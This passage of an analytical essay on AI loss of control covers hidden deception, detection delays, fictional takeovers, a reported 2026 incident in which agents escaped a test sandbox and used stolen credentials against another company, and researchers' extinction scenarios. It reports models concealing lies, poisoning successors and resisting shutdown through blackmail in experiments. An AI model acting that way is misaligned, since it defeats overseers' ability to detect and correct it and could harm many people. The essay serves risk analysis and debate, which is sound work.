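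Tests are not independent, however, if the AI can tell them apart from real use. An AI that recognises every test passes all 500 as easily as one. The reply also assumes that makers who catch a clumsy lie will understand it. They might treat it as an ordinary fault, train the model until the lie no longer appears, and then release the model. That training might solve the problem by removing the aim behind the lie, or it might only teach the model to lie less visibly, in which case the makers have lost their warning sign. They cannot tell which happened from the model's behaviour alone, and experiments on hidden goals are largely meant to find out which is more common.

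Automated research would make this harder. A misaligned AI, one whose aims differ from those its makers intended, could "poison" the development of its successors, as Chan and colleagues put it. Its hidden aim would then survive in later models, so frequent replacement would no longer give a model a reason to act early.

Bostrom's argument is also very hard to test, because if good behaviour could always be a trick, no record of it can reassure anyone. In 2015 the philosopher John Danaher compared the argument to some believers' defence that God may have reasons for permitting suffering that humans cannot understand. The objection is fair against the extreme version, in which the AI is already a flawless liar. But if deception develops gradually, makers should find cruder attempts in weaker systems. Finding none in a long and competent search would count against the gradual version. Any attempts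 they did find would show that AI can acquire the necessary aims, though not that it can hide them for long.

### Inattention without a clever machine

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which did not consider AI, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will produce serious accidents however careful their operators are. The parts of these technologies interact in ways that nobody can fully foresee, and they are also tightly coupled, so that one failure leads quickly to the next with little chance for anyone to intervene. Perrow called the accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built, not because they are frequent.

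His leading case was the nuclear plant at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open and cooling water began to escape. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had closed, but the light only indicated that the valve had received the signal to close. Another instrument suggested that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a second valve and stopped the leak, by which time the fuel was overheating. The operators had plenty of signs, but the signs fitted a wrong explanation, even though the machine was not trying to mislead them.

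Perrow doubted that more safety equipment would solve the problem, since every new alarm is another part that can interact with the rest. Researchers at Berkeley disagreed. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are also complex and tightly coupled, and found very few serious accidents. They credited constant training, backup systems and a culture in which junior staff could report mistakes without punishment. AI companies could copy some of this, but carrier crews repeat the same operations thousands of times, while an AI company changes its central component with every new model.

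Diane Vaughan, also a sociologist, examined what happens when people see a warning sign repeatedly. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in the cold. Hot gas had damaged a seal as early as the second shuttle flight, in 1981, although the design did not allow for any damage. Engineers analysed it and decided there was enough safety margin to keep flying. As more damage appeared on flights that returned safely, they expanded the range of damage they considered acceptable. The night before the last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued for a delay, but they could not prove their case with the data they had, and their managers overruled them.

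In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan called this process the *normalisation of deviance*. She found that most of those involved followed the rules and sincerely believed they were managing the risk. The detection delay was more than four years, in an organisation that had examined the damage many times and written reports about it.

Vaughan's work complicates Christiano's reassurance. In the formula, a slower takeoff helps because the warning time gets longer while the detection delay stays the same. But if many successive models behave strangely without doing serious harm, their makers can come to expect such behaviour, and the detection delay grows as well. Danny Hillis cheerfully told Joy that people would get used to gradual change, but Vaughan found that getting used to anomalies was the problem at NASA.

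Inattention is also a problem in a fast takeoff. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they could lose both the opportunities and the expertise they need to find problems. Automation could thus shorten the warning time while also making problems take longer to detect. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also acknowledges that full self-improvement might increase the risk of losing control and would make methods of monitoring AI much more important.

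Perrow and Vaughan both started from disasters and worked backwards. This is a good way to learn how competent people miss things, but it cannot show how often they do, because people rarely write books about organisations that noticed a similar problem and fixed it. Neither theory implies that AI companies will behave like NASA, because that depends on how the companies treat their own near misses.

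Loss of control could also happen gradually, without any accident. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests as well as they do partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to carry them on. When AI can fill these roles better or more cheaply, the institutions can function without people and have less reason to respond to them. States that rely on oil revenue instead of taxes often give little weight to their citizens' interests, and a state that relied on the output of AI might give them even less.

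No individual AI has to disobey for this to happen. Each company that replaces staff with AI may be acting sensibly, and one that refuses may lose to its competitors. The effects also reinforce each other. As people lose economic power, they lose the political influence they would need to pass laws protecting their economic position. The Kaczynski passage that alarmed Joy describes a similar slide into dependence, but Kulveit and colleagues also describe the incentives that would drive it and why people might be unable to reverse it.

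People could still use their property and votes to defend their interests, and AI systems that faithfully served individuals could help them do so. Kulveit and colleagues respond that legal rights depend on institutions that have reason to enforce them. We don't know whether institutions would still have those reasons if they no longer needed human labour, since states have always depended on it. Many signs would be visible along the way, such as a falling share of income going to wages or laws that no person had really drafted. But no engineer could fix the problem, and no single company could stop it by pausing. Even decades of warning might not be enough, because the people who understood the problem would first have to persuade everyone else to act at the same time.

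## Fictional takeovers compared with the scenarios researchers describe

The fear of becoming dependent on machines is older than computers. The English writer Samuel Butler raised it in the 1860s and later used it in his satirical novel *Erewhon*. KQED, a public broadcaster in California, notes that Butler barely touched on the idea that machines might become conscious. Later playwrights and film-makers gave that idea a much larger role, and most people think of the machines in those plays and films when they ask whether AI could escape control. Five of the best-known works give quite different accounts of how that happens.

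| Work | What goes wrong | Why | How fast | Do the makers notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* (1920), a play by Karel Čapek | Factory-made robots kill everyone on Earth except one man | A scientist has made some of them more like people, and they come to hate humans | Years of growing dependence, then a coordinated worldwide attack | Partly. The managers hear of a revolt but believe it has failed |
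| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | HAL, the computer that runs a spaceship, kills most of the crew | Partly unexplained. HAL claims that the crew would endanger the mission by disconnecting it | Days | Yes. The crew see HAL make a mistake and plan to disconnect it, but it reads their lips |
| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | The computer in charge of American nuclear weapons joins its Soviet counterpart and takes over the world | Its makers told it to prevent war, and it does so by ruling them | It stops obeying soon after they switch it on | Yes, but they have built it so that nobody can switch it off |
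| The *Terminator* films (from 1984) | Skynet, a military computer network, starts a nuclear war and then hunts the survivors | It becomes self-aware and sees all people as a threat | 25 days from going online to attacking | Yes. They try to switch it off, and it attacks |
| *The Matrix* (1999) | Machines keep people as a source of power, inside a simulated world | Unexplained. Even the rebels do not know which side struck first | Unexplained | Unclear. People celebrated the AI when it first appeared |

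In three of these works, people realise the danger while they can still try to switch the machine off. The makers of Colossus and Skynet fail because they have already given the machines control of their missiles. The last astronaut disconnects HAL, but only after it has killed everyone else on board.

Of the five works, *R.U.R.* is the most interesting on how people recognize a takeover. The factory's managers know that robots abroad have rebelled. When the mail boat arrives exactly on time, they take it as proof that order has returned, but the boat is carrying leaflets that call on robots to kill all humans. Like the operators at Three Mile Island, they were misled by a sign that fitted the wrong explanation.

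The characters in the play also disagree about the cause. *Robots Are Evil*, a 2014 Popular Science essay on killer machines in fiction, describes them arguing about it just before the robots break in. Dr Gall, the scientist, blames himself for making the robots more human. Helena, who persuaded him to do it, explains that she was afraid of them. Busman, the commercial director, thinks the company made too many. The essay treats the play as an allegory about the working class and argues that people who took it as a warning about robots misread it. This seems right about Čapek's intentions, but Busman could still have a point about what happens when everyone wants a product.

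### What researchers reject and what they keep

Researchers who worry about AI mostly reject the fictional idea that the danger begins when a machine becomes self-aware. Stone (2025), in *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity*, reports Bengio's view that an AI could threaten humanity without being self-aware. Bengio expects AI to keep developing unevenly, so there may never be a single moment when it reaches the human level. Emily Bender, a linguist and critic of the AI industry, told Stone that when people talk to a chatbot they are imagining a mind that isn't there. If she is right, HAL is less realistic as a character, but a machine can still outperform people without a mind, as Deep Blue presumably did when it beat Kasparov at chess.

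The scenarios researchers describe also don't depend on AI hating people. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. He argues in the CNN story *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Scripps News) that indifference would be enough. He thinks that if escaped AIs had any goal that more computers would help them achieve, and no reason to keep the world habitable, they would probably make it unlivable for people.

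The science fiction writer Ted Chiang finds this kind of story completely implausible. He told Stone that people who tell it are giving AI the values of Silicon Valley founders, who want growth whatever the consequences. But Soares's argument, that extra computing power is useful for a great many goals, does not depend on AI having those values. Chiang's objection applies better to the next step in the story, because a system that would benefit from more computers will not necessarily go to any lengths to get them.

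A long war that humans might win also suits films better than forecasts. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) quotes Bostrom asking when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. Bostrom thought this might be much more probable than heroes fighting off an army of robots, but not much fun to watch. The treacherous turn has the same drawback for a screenwriter, because nothing appears wrong until it is too late to act.

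Robots still appear in some researchers' scenarios, but more as builders than as soldiers. Soares worries about Elon Musk's plans for robots that could build factories and more robots, because people might pass the point of no return without realising it. Scripps News points out that Musk has repeatedly missed his own deadlines for selling his Optimus robot, let alone having it build copies of itself.

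*Colossus* is probably the closest of the five to what researchers fear. The computer's makers give it a goal that sounds good, and it pursues that goal in a way they would never have accepted. Bostrom's paperclip machine has the same fault. Both machines understand their instructions, and they can do harm without disliking anyone.

Researchers also take seriously the possibility that AI will resist being switched off. Bengio told Stone that in many experiments AI systems do bad things to avoid a shutdown. Stone lists blackmail and even murder among them, though the situations were invented and nobody was hurt. Melanie Mitchell, who studies human and machine intelligence at the Santa Fe Institute, offers a partial explanation. The models' training text includes stories about rogue AI, so they may be imitating those stories. She asks what difference this would make to the people affected.

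If a model resists shutdown because it has learned from stories about HAL, the cause might make little difference to a victim, but it would affect the remedy, because developers could change the training text or teach the model to play a different part. The model's behaviour would also not be independent evidence that the makers of *2001* understood computers.

People in fiction also tend to put the machine in charge of something dangerous. *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, cites a 2025 report by the research organisation RAND, which found that AI could not currently cause the use of nuclear weapons because command systems have strict safeguards. RAND warned that this could change if AI became part of the chain of decisions or gained unauthorised access. Of the fears in these films, this is the easiest to address, since governments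 can decide what they connect to their weapons.

An older objection to Skynet, that AI does only narrow jobs, is now outdated. In the 2014 Popular Science essay, the roboticist and novelist Daniel H. Wilson explained that an AI typically has a very limited set of inputs and outputs, such as those needed to apply a car's brakes. He called a walking, talking AI "very fanciful" and more than any problem required. He described the AI of his time accurately, but he was wrong that nobody would have a use for anything broader. Companies have since built systems that hold conversations, write software and carry out long tasks, because one product that does many jobs sells well.

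### Skynet and the incident of July 2026

AsiaOne, a news site in Singapore, reported that "Skynet Day" had become shorthand for 22 July 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The break-in took place earlier that month. The article suggested that *The Terminator* now looked more like a forecast than a fantasy. A fortnight later, The Irish Times ran a similar headline, *AI apes fiction as OpenAI and Anthropic models go rogue* (2026).

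In both the films and the incident, an AI system got past the limits its makers had set and did something they had not expected. But OpenAI's agents were taking a test of their hacking skills, and they used stolen credentials to enter another company's servers. They had no weapons and killed nobody, and there is no need to assume that they were self-aware or wanted to harm people. AsiaOne conceded that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand".

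The comparison with Skynet is most misleading about how quickly people recognize a loss of control. Skynet's operators understand immediately what has happened, but they are already too late. As The Irish Times pointed out, the companies in 2026 did not at first know that their models had got out. They could still act once they found out. Someone who expects a disaster like Skynet's will look for a dramatic moment that everyone notices, and may take little interest in how long detection takes.

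There are also so many films to choose from that a journalist could find a precedent for almost any accident after it happened. AsiaOne compared the same break-in to HAL reading lips, the velociraptors in *Jurassic Park* opening a door and the alien queen in *Aliens* learning to use a lift. In 2014, Popular Science complained about constant references to Skynet and compared them to an article on British national security mentioning that King Arthur might wake up and help.

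People also use the *Terminator* films as shorthand when discussing military AI. According to AsiaOne, General Paul Selva, then vice-chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke in 2016 of "the Terminator conundrum", the problem that machines might make life-or-death decisions before people had agreed on the rules. A Reddit user applied the name Skynet to Lavender, an Israeli system that ranks people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants. The Israeli military says that its analysts examine the targets independently. The important question about Lavender is how thorough those checks are, which the films don't help to answer.

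### The scenarios of September 2026

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. Reporters asked how this would happen. Coxon wrote that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", but other researchers tried to describe some.

The Associated Press described four possibilities: nuclear war, biological weapons, a runaway AI with a badly chosen goal, and a takeover of the internet. CNN's story covered a plague, robots and nuclear weapons. In *Doomsday tech*, an AFP story published by Prothom Alo, Stuart Russell suggested that an AI might use robots to make and spread new diseases, or persuade people to start a nuclear war. He added that a more advanced AI could kill in ways people do not understand, perhaps by removing the oxygen from the atmosphere. Russell stressed that he was not talking about current systems, and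 that he considered human misuse the greater risk for the next year or two.

Although the lists look similar, the same weapon can appear in very different scenarios. In RAND's biological scenario, people plan and carry out the attack, and AI helps them design the disease. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, imagines a superintelligent AI tricking a person into making and releasing one. Soares thinks an AI might do the work itself in an automated laboratory. Only Larsen and Soares are describing a loss of control. A terrorist whose AI obeys him still controls it, and its makers could prevent his attack by getting the AI to refuse his requests. That safeguard would not help if the AI itself initiated the attack.

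The nuclear scenarios differ in a similar way. Skynet controls the missiles directly, while the AI in Russell's scenario deceives the people who control them, partly by hacking into early-warning systems. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told CNN that nuclear facilities are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the public internet. This is a strong objection to the Skynet scenario but a weaker one to Russell's. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, had to be carried in on a USB drive, so an air gap can fail, though damaging equipment is very different from launching a missile.

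The internet scenario comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who warned that within months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet using a botnet, a network of computers infected with malicious software, and cause billions of dollars of damage. The Associated Press reports that some experts find this far-fetched because the internet is too divided for one attacker to take over all of it. But it adds that many organisations depend on a few providers of essential computing services, so an attacker might do great harm without taking over everything. Power, water, transport and banking could be disrupted. People could die, but humanity would survive, which is why Brown and Duguid set network failures aside in 2000. However, a society that had lost its networks for weeks might find it harder to deal with whatever had attacked them.

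### Khlaaf and Xing ask for evidence

Khlaaf also objects to how researchers make these claims. She told CNN that scientific claims, unlike religious arguments, must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would prove them wrong. For comparison, CNN's reporter noted that when Musk promises to put people on Mars within a few years, anyone can ask whether he has a suitable spacecraft or a lander. Predictions of extinction by AI rarely come with a similar list of things to check.

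Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, objects that such scenarios leave out physical steps. He compared making a dangerous virus to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece can make the model collapse. If a good design were enough, he said, drug development would be very easy. He also pointed out that designs for chemical weapons are already public, yet such weapons are rare because laws, police work and controls on supplies stop people from making them.

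CNN did not put these objections to Soares and Larsen, but its story includes their probable replies. Larsen notes that people already ask AI systems which laboratory experiments to run, so a much cleverer system might find someone to do the physical work. That helps answer Xing's point about who would do it, but the work could still go wrong in all the same ways. Soares's automated laboratory would face those difficulties too, unless the AI understood biology far better than people do.

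Soares does assume this, which is why he thinks the details don't matter. He worries about an AI that "can start from almost nothing" and develop better weapons than ours. Russell similarly argues that chimpanzees could not have listed the ways humans might wipe them out. In chess, we can confidently predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without knowing which moves either will play.

However, people trust that prediction because grandmasters have beaten many beginners, but there is no record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence. The chimpanzee comparison shows that people might be unable to name the method even if the danger were real, but it provides no evidence that anyone will build such an AI or that it would want to harm us. Xing calls appeals to an unfathomable intelligence "handwaving". He accepts them in casual conversation or a debate but wants measurable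 evidence before anyone makes law.

Khlaaf's test is fair to some of these claims but too harsh on others. Larsen told CNN that superintelligence will arrive unless people take deliberate steps to stop it. If it never arrives, he can say that people took those steps. But researchers can test smaller claims, such as whether models try to avoid shutdown, whether they can deceive the people who check them, and how much they help with laboratory work. Killing everyone on Earth is also much harder than killing a large number of people, so Xing's argument against extinction may give little reassurance about a smaller disaster.

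Some sceptics explain the scenarios by the psychology and interests of the people who tell them. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, told the Associated Press that such stories appeal to "a certain childish style of thinking" and help AI companies recruit. Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, told CNN that making a computer do what you want is a profound experience that seduces people into expecting limitless progress. Both explanations may be true but, like Myhrvold's reply to Joy, they do not show that the warnings are wrong.

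### Why a detailed story seems more likely

Khlaaf and Xing want researchers to be specific so that others can check what they say. This has a cost, because each added detail makes a story less likely to come true, while often making it more convincing. The rule from probability theory is

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

since every case in which A and B both happen is also a case in which A happens.

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people follow this rule. They told 142 students in British Columbia about Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second description sounded more like Linda, and 85% of the students chose it, but it cannot be more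 probable because it includes an extra condition.

The students might have taken "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman therefore changed the wording for another group to a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. Training in statistics helped, but 36% of graduate students who had taken several courses in the subject still made the error on a similar question.

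Some psychologists have since argued that part of the effect comes from the word "probable", which in everyday speech can mean something like "plausible". They also point out that people make far fewer errors when asked about numbers of cases. That probably explains some of the result, but Tversky and Kahneman also ran a version without the word. They asked students to bet on sequences of coloured die rolls, and 125 of them played for real money. Of those, 65% chose a sequence that was the same as another option with one roll added at the start, so it could win only if the shorter sequence also came up.

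The experiments on forecasting are the most relevant here. In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked some of a group of 245 students to estimate the chance that any flood in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in the following year. Others estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The average estimates (geometric means) were 2.2% for any flood and 3.1% for the flood with an earthquake, because the earthquake made the flood easier to imagine. No student saw both versions, so nobody knowingly contradicted themselves.

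Experienced people made the same mistake. At a conference in Istanbul that July, 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, answered similar questions. Those asked about a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union gave it an average chance of 0.14%. Those asked about the same break together with a Russian invasion of Poland gave it 0.47%, more than three times as much.

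Nobody in these experiments was asked about AI. But if the effect carries over, readers may find it easier to believe that an AI will trick a laboratory worker into releasing a virus than that AI will cause a catastrophe, although the first is only one example of the second. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky recommends looking at how many details a favourite futurist adds to each prediction. The advice also applies to people on his own side, such as Larsen, who helped to write *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how AI might develop. Its details let readers check it against events, but they also make it very unlikely that everything will happen as described.

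### An illustration: many steps and many routes

People can also make the opposite mistake. Tversky and Kahneman warn that when people judge probability by imagining scenarios, they judge an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps to be more likely than an equally probable one that could come about in many unlikely ways. A careful plan sounds likely to succeed, while each way it could fail sounds remote. Two calculations with invented numbers show how large both effects can be.

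Suppose a takeover scenario has ten steps, all of them necessary, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the ones before it have happened. The chance that the whole scenario comes true is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11, or about 11%.

Every step in the scenario is likely, but the whole scenario probably will not happen. A critic who shows this has made a good case against that scenario.

Now suppose that there are twenty different routes to disaster, each with only a 2% chance, and that they are independent, so that the success or failure of one has no bearing on the others. The chance that at least one of them happens is

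1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33, or about 33%.

A critic could correctly call each of the twenty routes very unlikely and still miss a one-in-three chance of disaster. Showing that one scenario, or even every scenario on a list, is improbable therefore does not establish how large the total risk is.

The 33% total depends on the assumed 2% chance for each route, so it does not show that the risk from AI is 33%. If each route had a 0.2% chance, the total would be about 4%. Someone can also easily raise the total by counting small variations as new routes. Similarly, a sceptic can lower the result of the first calculation by dividing the story into more steps without raising the chance of each one.

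Independence matters just as much, and the scenarios of September 2026 are not independent. In most of the versions where AI acts for itself, whether it uses a disease, robots or a nuclear war, people must first build an AI that is extremely capable and has aims they did not intend. Suppose the chance of this is 10%, and that each of the twenty routes would then have a 20% chance. Each still has a 2% chance overall, as before, but the total is now

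0.10 × (1 − 0.8²⁰) ≈ 0.099, or just under 10%.

The total can never exceed 10%, however many routes anyone adds, because without that AI none of them can happen.

This helps explain why Soares and his critics often seem to be discussing different things. Soares believes that a superintelligence would almost certainly find some route, so for him nearly all the uncertainty is about whether people build one with the wrong aims. Objections about USB drives and laboratory work hardly affect his estimate. A useful answer to him would have to give reasons to doubt that companies will build a superintelligence, or that it would have harmful aims. The practical objections matter much more for an AI that is only somewhat better than people, because it would have to get past the same obstacles as a human attacker and might well fail.

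### What fiction can and cannot show

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay is about people who respond to talk of advanced AI by mentioning *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. He says they talk about the films as if the events had happened somewhere and could therefore teach us what AI tends to do, even though they don't believe the films are prophecies. He had used the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" in a talk four years earlier, according to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*.

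Yudkowsky argues that stories are bad evidence about the future of AI because a novelist has to commit to one outcome, while a forecaster can give one outcome a 30% chance and another 45%, or admit to having no idea. He illustrates this with an unreadable parody in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20% probability.

The films also determine where a discussion starts. Yudkowsky describes the problem in bits of evidence, each of which halves the remaining possibilities. In his example, it would take about 100 bits to single out the world of *The Matrix* from all the ways AI might develop. Someone who begins by asking whether that world is coming has skipped the first 98. People then debate who would win a war against machines without asking why there would be a war or what other kinds of AI might be built.

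Yudkowsky admits making the same mistake. When someone used a character from a Vinge novel to argue that linking brains to computers would not make people much cleverer, he indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, before remembering that the character did not exist.

The films can mislead sceptics just as easily. Someone who pictures dangerous AI as a robot army will find both the absence of robot armies and Musk's delays with Optimus reassuring. The thought experiments that researchers use are also stories, and the paperclip machine is as memorable as HAL. But Bostrom presents it as an argument, so a critic can say exactly which step is wrong. It is still no better evidence than *Colossus* of how often real AI systems will behave that way.

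Tversky and Kahneman allow that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and help establish that an outcome is feasible. A good story can do some of this too. *Colossus* gives the builders of a military system a reason to ask whether anyone could still disconnect it, and *R.U.R.* might prompt a manager to ask what else could explain a reassuring sign. The answers have to come from examining real systems and the people who run them. The number of films about robot uprisings mainly reflects what audiences will pay to see, and would be the same whether the true risk were one in ten or one in a million.

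## What the record of forecasts says about surprise

Forecasts are easier to learn from than films, because people can check them when the date arrives. Brown and Duguid complained that forecasters leave out whatever will resist a technology. Some sceptics go further and conclude from the results of past forecasts that developments nobody foresaw usually decide the future. If they are right, today's warnings about AI may look as odd in thirty years as 1940 forecasts of uranium-powered cars do now.

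Several researchers have scored old forecasts systematically. The forecasters did better than this lesson suggests, although the scores don't quite measure what the sceptics are talking about.

### How often old forecasts came true

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the writers had been thinking. A 3 meant that the innovation had not happened yet but still might. About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which Albright counted as accurate.

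The panel gave its best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, the use of computers throughout business, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. It gave its worst to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and inexpensive missile defence. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, a far higher share than for the rest. Kay (1998), in *the future is not what it used to be*, similarly observed that someone who in 1966 had extended the past pace of change in materials, transport and medicine would have expected much more change than happened, and too little only in electronics. AI belongs to the field where forecasters did best, so the overall failure rate may overstate how often forecasts about AI will be wrong. But computers, lasers and satellites already existed in 1967, whereas an AI as capable as a person did not exist when people began predicting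 one.

Kahn and Wiener were much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind their list of a hundred innovations. It is not entirely clear what they meant, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, found a clue in a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations. They gave each of these a chance of between one in six and five in six, so they must have put the chances of the first hundred above five in six. Untrained people who say they are 90% sure of an answer to a fairly hard general knowledge question are right 70 to 80% of the time.

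Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found a similar hit rate for predictions Americans made in that period: fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Experts in the relevant subject did no better than other people. Predictions that things would stay the same were not significantly more accurate than predictions of change, so a sceptic cannot treat "nothing much will happen" as the safe guess.

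These studies might still give a misleading picture if researchers chose forecasters who were famous for being right. Holden Karnofsky, then joint head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to avoid this by choosing three writers who were famous for their stories: Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He asked the research firm Arb to score predictions from their nonfiction. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of what the three had published outside fiction, and marked each prediction as right, wrong or unclear. It also rated difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prediction with no existing trend behind it. The results for forecasts at least 30 years ahead appear in Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*:

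| Writer | Right | Wrong | Unclear | Share right, leaving out unclear | Right among difficult forecasts (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 1 of 17 |

Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and photographs, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He also expected vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. Heinlein correctly predicted that there would be no time travel.

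If the unclear cases count as failures, the three rates fall to 35%, 40% and 28%. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually filled one in from the writer's average, and individual scores are therefore open to argument. Arb's own report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022), concludes that the writers were neither great nor terrible. Karnofsky calls the record "fine", but admits that there is no agreed standard for this. He also has an interest in the conclusion, since he argues that people should take long-range forecasts about AI more seriously. Still, getting half of such forecasts right is much better than chance, because most specific inventions that someone might imagine never arrive.

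### What a hit rate leaves out

All these percentages show how many forecasts came true. The claim about surprise concerns how many of the important developments anyone had forecast:

hit rate = forecasts that came true ÷ all forecasts

coverage = important developments that someone forecast ÷ all important developments

Suppose that each of Kahn and Wiener's 45 successes was an important development. They foresaw 75% of such developments if the period produced 60, but only 10% if it produced 450, and their hit rate is the same in both cases. Nobody has a complete list of important developments, and people would disagree about what belongs on it, so we cannot tell from a hit rate whether most important developments go unforeseen.

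Wise offers better evidence on a related point. The Americans he studied were significantly worse at predicting the effects of technologies than the technologies themselves. Harm is one of those effects, so forecasters, and the people who build powerful AI, could be right that it is coming and wrong about the harm it does.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for a good study of many varied forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found none. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and they seldom had much reason to care about accuracy, because nobody planned to check. There was usually no simpler method to compare the forecasts with. Many were also too vague to score. A 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000 is easy to check, but a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by the same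 year is not. Whether it was right may depend on whether Deep Blue, which could only play chess, counts as such a machine.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these flaws by asking experts precise questions about politics and economics. Muehlhauser found that accuracy on the longer forecasts fell towards chance by less than he had expected, although people often cite Tetlock's results as proof that experts do no better than chance after five years. But most of the longer forecasts with published results looked only three to five years ahead, a short time compared with the gap between Joy's essay and 2030.

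### Forecasts of AI

Brooks relied on a study of 95 predictions when he dismissed other people's dates for human-level AI in 2014. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) took these predictions from a database of 257 statements about AI going back to 1950. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. The experts' dates were often fifty years apart. About a third of the experts (21 of 62) expected human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the date they wrote, as did 13 of the 33 non-experts. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and these had much the same pattern.

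Brooks took this to mean that experts do no better than laymen. In the study, the two groups made similar guesses, but most of the predicted dates had not yet arrived, so nobody could say which group was more accurate. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledge this and explain why they would expect experts to do badly. People develop good judgment when they quickly find out whether they were right, and someone who predicts AI in twenty years gets no such feedback.

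More recent forecasts have erred in both directions. *AI 2027*, the scenario Larsen helped write, appeared in April 2025. Its authors graded it in February 2026 and found that measurable progress in 2025 had been roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario. Forecasters in a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute made the opposite mistake. The typical AI expert expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in 2030. The typical superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predicting other events, expected 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did it in July 2025. Always moving predicted dates later to correct for past errors would therefore be a mistake.

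Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress that comes from "grind", meaning hard work and money, from progress that needs a new insight. Managers can often estimate how long a large project will take, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a famous problem. The AI systems of the 2020s needed both grind and insight. In June 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a design for neural networks that handles long stretches of text well. Hardly anyone in 2010 could have predicted when it would arrive. For several years after 2017, companies improved their models largely by making them bigger and training them on more text, so by 2020 a forecaster could learn a good deal by extending a curve. This is close to Albright's advice to look for technologies whose abilities keep growing while their costs keep falling.

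### What Joy, Kurzweil and Brooks expected

Joy's forecast runs to 2030, a little over three years from now. A good desktop processor in 2000 could do a few billion calculations per second, and a high-end graphics card in 2025 could do about 100 trillion, tens of thousands of times more. That is roughly in line with Moore's law, but Joy's factor of a million now looks ambitious unless one counts chips specialised for AI. Nobody has built a self-replicating robot, and nanotechnology has produced nothing like gray goo. Joy was more clearly wrong to dismiss runaway software as a nuisance, but he was right that a huge increase in computing power would take machines much closer to human abilities.

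Kurzweil, whose book had alarmed Joy, made enough dated predictions in 1999 that others could score them. According to Karnofsky, Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 were right about as often as they were wrong. His predictions for 2019 were much worse. Assessors called 52% of them simply false, and those at least partly false outnumbered those at least partly true by almost three to one.

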